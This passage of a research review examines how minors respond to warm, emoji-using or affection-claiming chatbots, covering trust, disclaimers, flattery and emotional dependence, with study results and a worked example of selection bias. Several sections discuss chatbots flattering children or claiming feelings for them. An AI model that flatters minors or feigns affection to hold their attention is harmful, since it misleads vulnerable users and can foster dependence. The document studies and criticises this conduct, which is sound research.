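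This happened partly because GPT-4.5 wrote both chats. The researchers had asked it for a "best friend" who feels with the user and for a caring assistant that speaks "in a third-person style". A third chat, in which the chatbot was warm but claimed nothing about itself, would have helped. For example, it could have said, "That sounds rotten, especially when you'd put thought into it. Which idea do you most want them to hear?" If young people liked this as much as the relational chat, a company could drop the claims of feeling without making the chatbot less appealing to them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tone and relational cues are hard to separate, and suggest varying narrower elements in future studies.

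The comparison between parents and children is also flawed because the two groups saw different answer options. The young people chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", while the parents' options added descriptions, calling one "the friendly 'best-friend' chatbot" and the other "the honest 'helper' chatbot". Few parents would want to reject a chatbot described as honest, so the labels may explain part of the difference between the generations.

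Participants also read other people's chats instead of having their own. A student who is upset might find "I care" more comforting than a reader does, or might find it hollow after a few evenings. Emotional closeness was measured with a single item, and it is unclear what it means to feel close to a chatbot that has been talking to someone else. Finally, 58% of the young people in the sample had used a companion app, and a third had received a mental health diagnosis at some point.

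The main result is probably still right, because the gaps in closeness and human-likeness were large and remained after every adjustment. The experiment shows that a combination of friendly cues appeals to this age group, but not which of them a designer would need to remove.

### Taking the bundle apart

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) varied a chatbot's identity, emotional language and emoji use separately, although not with minors in mind. The chatbot was either "AI-Bot-002" with a robot picture or "Jamie" with a human silhouette. Only some groups saw it express strong feelings such as sadness and self-blame, and only some saw it use emoji. The same method would suit the school-project chats well.

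Much of a chatbot's warmth seems to come from talking about its own feelings. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) compared chatbots that revealed different things about themselves while making recommendations. In both tasks tested, users found the chatbot that disclosed emotions warmer than the one that disclosed facts. Sharing opinions without emotion did not make a chatbot seem noticeably warmer. These chatbots are old, but people's reactions to statements like "I felt sad" have probably changed less than the technology.

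An optimistic outlook may also increase trust slightly. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) varied a chatbot's attitude, air of authority and style of reasoning. People trusted a pessimistic chatbot 0.22 points less than an optimistic one, while authority and reasoning style made no difference to trust. Together, the three explained under 2% of the variation in trust.

People can also trust a chatbot without finding it especially human. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations. Warmth and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand what someone thinks or feels) predicted how human a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness. A homework tutor could therefore try to earn a child's trust by being good at maths, without pretending to be a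 friend.

Live conversation may also affect trust differently from reading. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026), 52 people had friendly chats with an AI on five consecutive days and also kept a journal for comparison. They rated AI as much more empathetic after the chats than after journaling (67.8 against 51.6), but their trust in it hardly differed (3.30 against 3.25). The study did not compare the chats with a plainer chatbot, so the rise in perceived empathy may come from talking to any responsive machine, friendly or not.

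### What emoji do in a chatbot's messages

Emoji tend to help when people communicate with each other. RMIT's *Emojis help students accept online feedback* describes research by the psychologist Robyn Moffitt, in which a smiley in written feedback made the marker seem warm and competent. *Influence of Emojis on Online Trust Among College Students* measured trust through an investment game with 99 students. Students in the group with positive emoji sent an average of 5.81 yuan, compared with 4.06 yuan in the group without emoji. Negative emoji made no significant difference.

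The results for chatbots are less encouraging. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots in mental Health*, tested emoji in mental health conversations with ChatGPT. Petrova (2026), in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, reports that the team showed transcripts to 394 people in the United States and 401 in China. ChatGPT's replies contained emoji in some transcripts and only plain text in others.

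Emoji lowered the Americans' ratings of information quality, the closest these experiments come to measuring competence. When the person in the transcript was sharing painful feelings, emoji also made the Americans less willing to use the service. The Chinese participants gave similar ratings whatever the style, but many of their scores were already near the top of the scale, so emoji could do little to raise them.

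Emoji may not matter much in an ordinary service. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Are emojis better?* that users' satisfaction depended on whether the AI had solved their problem, and that emoji did not directly change it. They also recorded electrical activity in the brain. Emoji produced larger responses of two kinds, one that researchers associate with emotional arousal and one that they associate with conflicting information. When emoji were present, the conflict response was larger if the service had failed. A smiling face might seem out of place beside "Sorry, I can't help with that", though brain signals of this kind are only an indirect guide to what someone thinks.

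There is little evidence on disclosure. *A Conversational Approach to Well-being Awareness Creation and Behavioural Intention* (Azzini, Baroni and Celino, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Fadhil and colleagues, in which people seemed confident about sharing information on their mental well-being when the dialogue included emoji, though the effect depended on the topic.

For their own experiment on healthy habits, Azzini and colleagues built three versions of a well-being counsellor called Allegra, one formal, one informal, and one informal with multimedia. The style had no significant effect on users' awareness of healthy living or their intention to change.

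Emoji thus seem to fairly reliably make a human sender come across as warmer, but they can make a chatbot seem less serious when the subject is serious. The number of emoji could matter too, since one smiling emoji may be fine where a dozen would look silly. Lee and colleagues hope to test this next.

### The nearest test with teenagers

None of these emoji experiments was designed to study minors. The closest study that was used GIFs instead of emoji. In *Emotional Reactions and Likelihood of Response to Questions*, Mariamo, Temcheff and colleagues (2021) showed 96 questions to 19 teenagers aged 14 to 17 and asked them to imagine that a mental health chatbot was asking. Eight basic questions, on subjects such as mood and peer pressure, each had 12 versions that varied in tone (friendly or formal), format (open-ended, yes/no or multiple-choice) and whether they included a GIF.

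The teenagers felt better about questions with a GIF, but were no more likely to say they would answer them. A friendly tone had no significant effect on either measure. They were most willing to answer when they could pick from a list, so a company that wanted teenagers to reveal more might get further by listing possible answers than by adding a GIF.

In conversation afterwards, ten of the teenagers said they liked the friendly tone, and some called it "relatable" or "human-like". Several also said that an overly friendly chatbot seemed to be "trying too hard". Two preferred the formal tone because the friendly one made them feel the chatbot wasn't taking them seriously. The study had 19 participants and no real chatbot, so it could easily have missed modest effects. The complaint about trying too hard still matters, because adults usually write the slang.

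No published experiment appears to have changed only the emoji in a chatbot's messages and measured the effect on minors. Some evidence suggests that children read emoji roughly as adults do. In Verheijen and Mauro's *Emoji use by children and adults*, both groups stuck emoji magnets onto printed social media messages and had similar intuitions about where emoji belonged. However, this task does not show how children interpret emoji sent by a chatbot.

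In *Assessing the impact of emojis in personality-imbued chatbots* (2025), Kuhail, AL-Shamaileh and colleagues had 153 university students talk to a conscientious advising chatbot and an extroverted one, each with and without emoji. Researchers could repeat the study with ten-year-olds and a homework tutor, then ask the children whether they thought the tutor liked them.

### Does a playful voice help children learn?

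One argument for playfulness is that it can keep a discouraged child from giving up. "Incorrect. Try again." may be enough for a confident pupil, but a child who already thinks she is bad at maths may close the app. A joke or a smile can show her that the mistake isn't serious. Written feedback lacks facial expressions and tone of voice, so Moffitt recommends emoji to teachers who mark work online.

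Emoji can also help children learn. Five apples in a row show a six-year-old what 3 + 2 means, and a whale emoji next to the word "whale" helps a child who is just learning to read it. Emoji like these are closer to textbook illustrations than to affection, and a ban on all emoji for children would remove them too.

Amaefule and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering children's acceptance of educational apps*, gave 103 children aged 9 to 14 an app for memorising a one-sentence learning plan each day for 27 days. The children sometimes reread the plan, sometimes put its words back in order and sometimes expressed its meaning in emoji. The researchers designed the emoji activity to be more enjoyable and useful than the other two, and they note that educational apps with game-like elements get more use. To turn "I will revise after dinner" into emoji, a child has to think about what it means, which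 isn't required when the app adds the emoji.

More enjoyment does not necessarily mean more learning. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested an animated tutor and spoken encouragement separately in *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning*. College students answered 15 multiple-choice questions about the immune system and then saw an explanation of each answer. Some heard "You're doing great!" after a correct answer and "Keep going, do not lose heart" after a wrong one. Some saw a man's head and shoulders on the screen, with moving lips and slight nods.

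Spoken encouragement made the students more engaged. The animated tutor slightly lowered their scores on transfer questions, which test whether learners can apply what they learned to something new. Students who had both were the most motivated but did not perform better. Students with these features also spent less time on the explanations, perhaps because the face and voice distracted them.

Tang and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which animated tutors improved learning overall, but also individual studies that found no benefit or some harm, so their result doesn't settle whether animated tutors help. Their students were also adults. A seven-year-old might need the animated face to stay on task, or might be distracted by it from the biology lesson.

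Children sometimes keep asking a chatbot questions even when its replies are not very playful. The prompt for Vahedian Movahed and Martin's question-answering chatbot did not mention jokes, emoji or friendship, and a typical answer was that the first Jordan shoes came out in 1984. The playful part was the pictures on the screen. Many pupils still asked several questions, although their interest in topics such as dinosaurs and trainers may be the main reason.

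The evidence on learning supports jokes, pictures and encouragement more than claims of affection. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the tutor praised students only when they were right. The students were more engaged, without the tutor saying that it was proud of them or would always be there.

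## Whether children trust a chatbot as they would a person

A promise such as "I'll always be here for you" matters more if the child believes it. Vahedian Movahed and Martin call children less equipped than adults to judge how reliable a chatbot is, and the idea that minors are more susceptible runs through much of the debate. It combines three claims:

- Minors attribute more mind to a chatbot, such as feelings, beliefs or intentions.
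- They trust it more, so they turn to it more readily or accept what it tells them.
- They are worse at discounting flattery and at seeing that someone may profit from it.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A four-year-old who thinks her talking bear is lonely may still laugh at it for calling a cow a horse. A fifteen-year-old may know that ChatGPT is a program and still copy its answers unchecked. Testing any of the claims requires comparing minors with adults, which few studies do.

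### Whether children see more of a mind in it

*Theory of AI Mind* compared how children and adults reason about people and voice assistants. It adapted the false-belief task, in which participants work out what someone who has missed some information believes. For example, if a girl leaves the room and her brother moves her chocolate, she will look for it in the old place. Unlike two people, two voice assistants may automatically know the same things, because they can draw on the same system. The adults understood this, but children aged three to eight treated the two devices just like two people.

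That is a mistake about how the devices work, and it doesn't show that the children thought the devices had feelings. A child who has never heard of a server has little reason to guess that two speakers share information.

As children get older, they seem to treat machines less like humans but trust the information machines give them more. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hoehl and colleagues that found both trends. Making a chatbot seem less human might therefore help a five-year-old more than a twelve-year-old.

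Most figures for older children and teenagers come from surveys. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots* reports that 35% of young British users said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* puts the share at 50% among children with special educational needs or a condition that requires professional help. But a teenager can say that a chat feels like talking to a friend without believing that the chatbot is a friend. Six in ten parents in the survey worried that their children thought chatbots were real people, but this doesn't show how many children believed it.

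Adults also vary in how readily they see a chatbot as a person, and the youngest are not always the most inclined to do so. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, showed 1,530 American adults a simulated chatbot that either spoke or only wrote, and called itself either "I" or "the system". The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, scored consistently lower for anthropomorphism than older generations. If familiarity with chatbots explains this, a sixteen-year-old could also be less likely than a grandparent to think of a chatbot as a person.

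### Pretending that a toy is alive

Very young children often talk to things that can't hear them. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes pretend play as using imagination to transform objects, people or situations, such as turning a cardboard box into a spaceship. Simple forms of it appear at around 18 months.

A girl who says her doll is hungry is pretending, and she would be astonished if the doll ate a biscuit. She also decides what the doll says, when it is asleep, and when it stops being a baby and becomes a patient. If she tells it "I love you", she makes up any answer herself.

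When a child plays with a toy that answers, the toy supplies some of the words she would otherwise make up herself. She doesn't choose what it says, and its replies are evidence that something has picked up her words. If it says "I love you too", she can take this as part of the game or as a statement of what the toy really feels, and the wording doesn't settle which is right. She may also switch between the two within a minute. Oh and colleagues describe research in which toys simulated emotions and remembered what children had told them. The children saw these toys as social beings even when the toys did not respond as expected.

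Watching a child play is therefore a poor way to find out what she believes. A researcher could learn more by asking her outside the game whether the toy minds being in the cupboard, or by seeing whether she gives up something she wants for its sake. A child who leaves a birthday party early because her robot is alone probably isn't just pretending.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children at London children's centres as they met Gabbo, an AI soft toy made by Curio. *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, and how one suggested hide-and-seek. One of the researchers, Emily Goodacre, cautioned that this might just be vivid imagination. Children also do these things with ordinary teddy bears, and the account mentions no comparison with a silent toy.

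Goodacre also thought children could form an unhealthy relationship with a toy that, as one early-years worker put it, they "think loves them back, but doesn't".

Gabbo often responded poorly to pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. A silent teddy would have worked better for this game, because the child would have opened the present for it. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided."

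In another exchange, a three-year-old said "I'm sad", and the toy misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The child's sadness may well have been real, even if the child was only pretending that the toy was alive. Goodacre worries that children will take feelings like this to a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either.

Failures like these can also put children off. In the University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), eight children began by asking AI toys polite questions, such as what their names were. After the conversation broke down, they called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean. Manufacturers will presumably improve the toys' hearing and conversation, and children will then lose these accidental reminders that they are talking to a machine.

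Oh and colleagues asked 10 American parents of children aged 4 to 15 to imagine AI as a partner in pretend play, and showed them two storyboards. The parents both valued and feared its ability to take on any character and adapt to the child. They thought it might help a child who finds role play hard, or help a tired parent join in, but it might also do the imagining for the child, or the child might become attached to it. They did not want it in their children's play without understanding how it worked and its long-term effects. Ten interviews can't show how common these views are, and the parents were judging an idea rather than a toy their children had used.

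### A parent or ChatGPT: the Uppsala study

An experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden tested trust by making children choose between a chatbot and their own parent. The researchers preregistered the study and tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds during 2025. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail.

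Each child could use a smartphone to ask a parent in a nearby room, or an iPad to ask ChatGPT in voice mode. For each of 21 questions, the child chose one of the two, and only that one answered. The researchers muted the microphones between turns so that parents didn't know when their child had chosen ChatGPT instead. The researchers also told ChatGPT to give age-appropriate answers and ask no follow-up questions.

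Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as what the child's first word was. The other seven required the child to interpret other people, such as someone who keeps looking at you and says nothing.

The researchers scored each set from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). The last two columns convert the average scores into the number of questions out of seven that went to ChatGPT, assuming each choice moved the score by one point.

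| Type of question | Score, age 6 | Score, age 8 | To ChatGPT, age 6 | To ChatGPT, age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +2.23 | +2.09 | 4.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Other people | +2.74 | +2.83 | 4.9 of 7 | 4.9 of 7 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | −4.26 | 2.2 of 7 | 1.4 of 7 |

The researchers had expected children to prefer ChatGPT for questions about facts and parents for questions about the child's own life. They made no prediction for questions about other people, because children might have thought that only a human could explain feelings. The children treated questions about other people much like factual questions, such as those about the moon. The score was slightly higher for other people than for facts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

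Preferring a machine is surprising here because, unlike the distance to the moon, the meaning of a stare depends on who is staring and what happened at break time. A parent may know some of that, but ChatGPT could only guess.

Overall, 82% of the children said ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% of the six-year-olds. Yet only one eight-year-old in 35 said their parent knew more than the AI, while the six-year-olds were evenly split. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

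Several features of the experiment probably favoured ChatGPT. Each child had just chatted with it for about five minutes and then watched a demonstration of what it could do. The researchers had given it the child's name and interests before the chat. ChatGPT was also new, whereas the children could still ask a parent questions after the session. The researchers tested the two age groups at different times, so the differences between them may not be due to age alone. All the families came from one fairly homogeneous university city, and nobody asked the children why they made their choices.

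The study also had no adult participants, so its results don't show that children trust ChatGPT more than adults do. An adult who wonders why a colleague keeps staring might well ask ChatGPT before asking a parent.

### Asking a machine and believing it

The Uppsala children chose whom to ask, but that doesn't show whether they would have believed ChatGPT over a parent who disagreed. Older experiments suggest that children's preference for asking a source can differ from their trust in it. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), 30 children aged five and six could learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or a person. They preferred to ask the Echo but did not trust it more than the person.

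PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes research in which children aged three to six watched a robot and a human name objects, then decided which one to ask and believe. The children preferred whichever had named the objects correctly. When both had, they tended to choose the robot.

Some older pupils test a chatbot themselves. One of the 12- to 14-year-olds who used Vahedian Movahed and Martin's chatbot asked it how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly, already knowing the answers, and decided that she could rely on it. Another did the same with the prices of trainers. This is a sensible way to check a chatbot's facts on those subjects, but it can mislead a child who then asks about a quarrel with a friend, because getting facts right doesn't show that the chatbot's advice is fair.

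Some evidence contradicts the claim that children are more trusting than adults. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which school-age children were more sceptical than adults of a robot that made mistakes, and their scepticism increased with age. Children's trust also depends on the subject. *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* found that children preferred to ask a human about their health, partly because they thought a chatbot could not experience things or empathise.

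Children may find it harder to spot a chatbot's mistakes in everyday use than a robot's in a laboratory. The news site DIGIT reports that few of the British children aged 8 to 17 in Ofcom's research questioned the accuracy of AI answers. A robot that calls a ball a shoe is plainly wrong, but a chatbot's mistakes are usually fluent and concern something the child doesn't already know, so even a child who is good at spotting unreliable speakers may see no sign that the chatbot is wrong.

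Adults can also trust chatbots too much. People normally give their own judgement more weight than someone else's advice, but In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which users gave the AI's advice more weight than their own first estimate. Children who trust chatbots too much may therefore trust them no more than their parents do.

### Telling children that it has no feelings

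One proposed remedy is for the chatbot to tell children plainly what it is. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) tested how descriptions of a robot's mind affect children aged six to nine. Across three studies, 287 children saw pictures of robots that differed only in colour. The researchers described one robot as able to understand, remember and choose, another as able to feel happiness, sadness and love, a third as able to feel hunger and pain, and a fourth as able to do none of these things.

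In the first study, 95 children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). These are the averages for three of the robots.

| Question | No mind | Can understand | Can feel emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 0.39 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Would you want to be friends with it? | 1.19 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| How nice is it? | 1.48 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2.07 |

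Children rated the robot without a mind much lower on every question, so children this young do respond to what adults tell them. But a chatbot that says "I don't have feelings" still talks, remembers and answers questions, which makes it more like the robot that can understand. Children wanted to befriend that robot almost as much as the one with emotions, and rated it only slightly less nice.

In the first study, children were not told what the understanding robot lacked, so some may have assumed that it also had feelings. A later version corrected this and checked that children had understood the descriptions. Across the studies, children began to judge robots differently according to their kind of mind between the ages of seven and eight, and the difference grew with age. A disclaimer about feelings may therefore mean little to a six-year-old.

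It may also leave children's trust in facts intact. Children in the last study preferred to trust the robot that could understand over the one with emotions for factual information, but showed no such preference in a social situation. This would suit a homework tutor, since children have to believe its arithmetic but don't have to think it loves them.

In Kim and colleagues' two written chats, older children found the chatbot that said it had no feelings less human-like and somewhat less trustworthy, but the chats also differed in other ways.

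None of these children talked to the robot or chatbot they were judging, and a warm conversation could undo much of a disclaimer's effect. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier experiments, found that children felt closer to robots that were responsive or interacted in an emotional way, and that responsiveness was also associated with trust. Oh and colleagues point to a theory that people apply social expectations to machines that communicate like people, even when they know the machines aren't human. If so, a child could correctly say that a chatbot has no feelings and still feel rude for ending the conversation.

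No published experiment appears to have tested whether the effect of a disclaimer lasts through a long, friendly conversation with a current chatbot. Researchers could tell half the children in a study that the chatbot has no feelings, then give a warm version to half of those who were told and half of those who weren't, and a neutral version to the rest. They could question all the children at the start, after twenty minutes and a week later. They could also test whether one reminder in the middle of the conversation works better than one at the beginning.

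Teaching children how AI works may have a more lasting effect than just telling them about it. Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Druga and Ko in which children trained small machine-learning models. The children became more sceptical of what devices could do, and came to attribute a device's behaviour more to the people who had programmed it. Gredebäck is leading a similar project with preschoolers. According to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *Giving preschoolers an intuitive theory of AI*, the children will interact with a robot and learn how it processes information and what its limits are.

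### Whether children see through flattery

To discount a compliment, a child has to notice that she hasn't earned it and think of a reason why the speaker might say it anyway. That reason is harder to think of with a chatbot than with a person, because the company that may profit from the praise isn't visible in the conversation.

Seeing a chatbot as a machine doesn't necessarily protect a child from flattery. The child may accept its praise because computers have no reason to be nice, just as a child who thinks of it as a friend may accept the praise because friends are kind. A disclaimer that the chatbot has no feelings could even make its flattery more convincing, if it leads the child to think the chatbot is neutral.

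Adults are also poor at recognizing a chatbot's flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, they rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective. No published study appears to have given minors and adults the same flattering chatbot and compared how well each group recognized the flattery, so the claim that minors are worse at it rests on indirect evidence.

Ozturk and colleagues had 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 build chatbots that they considered trustworthy. Using a slider for how confident the chatbot sounded, those aged 10 to 13 chose significantly higher settings than those aged 14 to 18, although these groups had only 24 and 15 members. Some of the younger ones deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because they worked as intended. By that standard, a chatbot built to flatter would be trustworthy as long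 as it flattered. The older students were more likely to link trust to a chatbot being open about its limits.

One six-year-old in the Uppsala study, asked whether the AI could make mistakes, replied, "Yes, he just lied." The child was suspicious of the machine itself, not of the people who made or ran it.

Teenagers can reason about motives much better than younger children, but they may do so less well when they want approval. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* reviews research showing that teenagers reason well in neutral situations but become more prone to risk when social feedback or immediate rewards are involved. That research is mostly about the influence of other people, especially peers, and a chatbot's approval may matter much less. Some teenagers are also quick to notice insincerity, like those who told Mariamo and colleagues that an overly friendly chatbot was trying too hard.

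ADM+S's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics* describes an Australian pilot workshop in which children aged six to nine compared a voice chatbot designed to "always agree" with one designed differently. Researchers could show both chatbots the drawing of a horse with all its legs at one end, then ask the children and a group of adults which chatbot they would trust to say whether the drawing was ready for a competition.

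## Emotional dependence and other effects on minors

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot so heavily to manage feelings that the user struggles to stop or turns away from people. A teenager can know that a chatbot has no feelings and still be unable to fall asleep without talking to it. Some minors do become dependent, by their own accounts. It is much less certain how many do, and whether the chatbot's flattery and affection contribute.

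### Dependence, attachment and frequent use

Four invented teenagers might each spend two hours a day with a chatbot.

- **Frequent use:** A girl asks ChatGPT dozens of revision questions and forgets about it when her exams end.
- **Liking:** A boy role-plays with a pirate character because it makes him laugh. He would happily play something else.
- **Attachment:** A girl is fond of a character and would be sad to lose it, but she sees her friends as often as before.
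- **Emotional dependence:** A boy can calm down only by messaging a character. He has tried to stop twice, and he no longer answers his friends.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, similarly distinguish attachment from emotional dependence. They describe attachment as a bond with an AI that may not impair a person's life. Their definition of emotional dependence requires a continuing need for the conversations and discomfort when they stop, but does not require withdrawal from other people.

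The distinction between use and emotional dependence matters because the two can have opposite associations with loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, but that among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. A survey that recorded only hours of use would not have shown this difference. The participants were surveyed only once, and because they were older adults, the findings are not direct evidence about teenagers.

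### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with each statement in a short list. They have taken these statements from very different sources.

- **Smartphone addiction:** Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, adapted five statements from scales for phone use. One is "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence".
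- **Close relationships:** Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, took five statements about craving a partner and replaced the partner with AI. Zhao and colleagues combined statements from a scale of this type with others about rapport with a robot.
- **General reliance:** Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, reprint an 11-statement scale that doctors could use with teenagers. It includes "I have trouble completing work or other responsibilities without generative AI".
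- **Screening questions:** Gong and Li (2026), in *The adaptive ecological trap*, asked pupils six yes/no questions, such as whether they had lied to parents or teachers about their AI use. Four yeses counted as a tendency towards dependency.

A pupil who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT could score high on the general scale without feeling any affection for the chatbot, while one who is in love with a character but does her own homework might score fairly low. The two need different help, though a parent might call both dependent on AI.

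The cut-off also affects how many pupils count as dependent, and a stricter one would have given Huang and colleagues lower figures from the same answers. They classed 17% of their Chinese pupils as dependent in spring 2022 and 24% that autumn. Pupils answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), and an average above 2 counted as dependence. If 2 meant "disagree" and 3 meant "agree", a pupil who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent.

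*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found this confusion throughout the field. Researchers used "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" almost interchangeably, and several never defined their term. One team wrote that AI dependency was now recognised as a form of addiction, while another said in the same year that dependence was milder than addiction. Comparing the 24% with the 9% of American teenagers who regard a companion as a friend therefore doesn't show that Chinese teenagers have the bigger problem.

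### What surveys of teenagers have found

The simplest studies question a group of teenagers once. In *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025) surveyed 303 Belgian secondary pupils in August and September 2023 about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. The pupils' average age was nearly 16, and 70% had used My AI. Those users rated how often they felt each of several emotions after a chat, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often").

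Most pupils felt rather little emotion. Positive emotions, such as enthusiasm and inspiration, averaged 2.04, and negative ones, such as distress and nervousness, averaged 1.58. Younger pupils were more likely to have used My AI and reported more positive emotions (a standardised coefficient of −0.24 for age). A 13-year-old would score about half a point higher on positive emotions than a 17-year-old. Age made no difference to negative emotions, and gender and family wealth made no difference to either kind.

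Vanhoffelen and colleagues suggest that younger teenagers may benefit more from My AI, or may trust it too readily and overrate it. The survey can't separate these explanations. Younger teenagers also tend to report more positive emotions in general, so part of the difference may not be due to the chatbot.

Two Chinese surveys from November 2025 measured dependence itself. Yang and colleagues asked 1,589 pupils about anxiety and emotional abuse, which they defined to include emotional neglect. Zhao and colleagues asked 1,622 pupils about anxiety and narcissistic traits, which include entitlement and strong sensitivity to shame and others' judgement. In both surveys, pupils who scored higher on either measure tended to be more dependent.

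| Trait | Survey | Correlation with dependence | Variation in dependence it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissistic traits | Zhao and colleagues | 0.30 | 9% |
| Emotional abuse or neglect | Yang and colleagues | 0.21 | 5% |
| Anxiety | Yang and colleagues | 0.17 | 3% |
| Anxiety | Zhao and colleagues | 0.15 | 2% |

These associations are small to moderate, so a teacher who knew only that a pupil was anxious could predict very little about that pupil's dependence on AI. Anxiety also explained only about 16% of the link between emotional abuse and dependence, so most of that link must have other explanations. Loneliness and the time pupils spent with AI might be among them, but Yang and colleagues had no data on either.

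The two surveys' results for anxiety agree, but some pupils may have been in both, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. The surveys took place in the same month and share two authors, and the pupils' average ages are almost identical (14.62 and 14.64).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot suits teenagers with narcissistic traits because it is always attentive and seldom judges them. If so, a flattering chatbot should attract them more than a frank one. Neither survey recorded how the pupils' chatbots talked, so neither can test this.

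### An invented example with 1,000 teenagers

Even if a later survey did record style and found that teenagers with warm chatbots were more anxious than teenagers with plain ones, the warmth might not be the cause. The following example shows how the same result could appear if the chatbots had no effect on anyone.

Of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are anxious before they first use a chatbot. Each teenager picks a warm chatbot or a plain one. Anxious teenagers like reassurance, so 70% of them pick the warm one, compared with 40% of the others.

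| | Anxious | Not anxious | Total | Share who are anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | 140 | 320 | 460 | 30% |
| Plain chatbot | 60 | 480 | 540 | 11% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Anxiety is nearly three times as common among users of the warm chatbot. The correlation between warmth and anxiety is 0.24, stronger than the link between anxiety and dependence in either Chinese survey. Nobody's anxiety has changed, so the gap comes entirely from who chose which chatbot.

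This kind of selection could even hide a benefit. Suppose the warm chatbot cures 28 of its 140 anxious users of their anxiety. Its users would still be more than twice as likely to be anxious as the others (24% against 11%), so a survey would make it look harmful.

Random assignment solves the problem. If researchers gave 500 of these teenagers the warm chatbot and 500 the plain one, each group would start with about 100 anxious members. If the warm chatbot cured one in five of its anxious members, about 16% of its group would still be anxious, compared with 20% of the other group, and the benefit would be visible.

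In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the young people who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, which is some evidence that anxious teenagers tend to choose warm chatbots. This doesn't rule out a harmful effect as well, because an anxious teenager might choose a warm chatbot and then become more anxious by using it.

### Whether distress comes before dependence

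Following the same people over time can show whether depression and anxiety came before AI dependence or after it. Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, whose average age was 13, about all three in the spring term of 2022 and again in the autumn.

The researchers used a cross-lagged model. They compared pupils who were equally dependent in spring to see whether the more depressed ones had become more dependent by autumn. They also compared pupils who were equally depressed in spring to see whether the more dependent ones had become more depressed by autumn.

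| Spring measure | Autumn measure | Standardised effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | Yes |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | Yes |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | No |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 | No |

Distress therefore came before dependence, not the other way round. The effect was modest. A pupil who was one standard deviation more depressed in spring was about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent in autumn. Dependence is unlikely to have had a large effect on later depression over those months, since the sample was large and a rough calculation from the published figures puts that effect between −0.01 and 0.05.

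The pupils' motives for using AI partly explain the pattern. Depressed and anxious pupils became more likely to use AI to escape their problems or to avoid being alone, and pupils with those motives became more dependent on it. Using AI for fun or for information did not predict later dependence.

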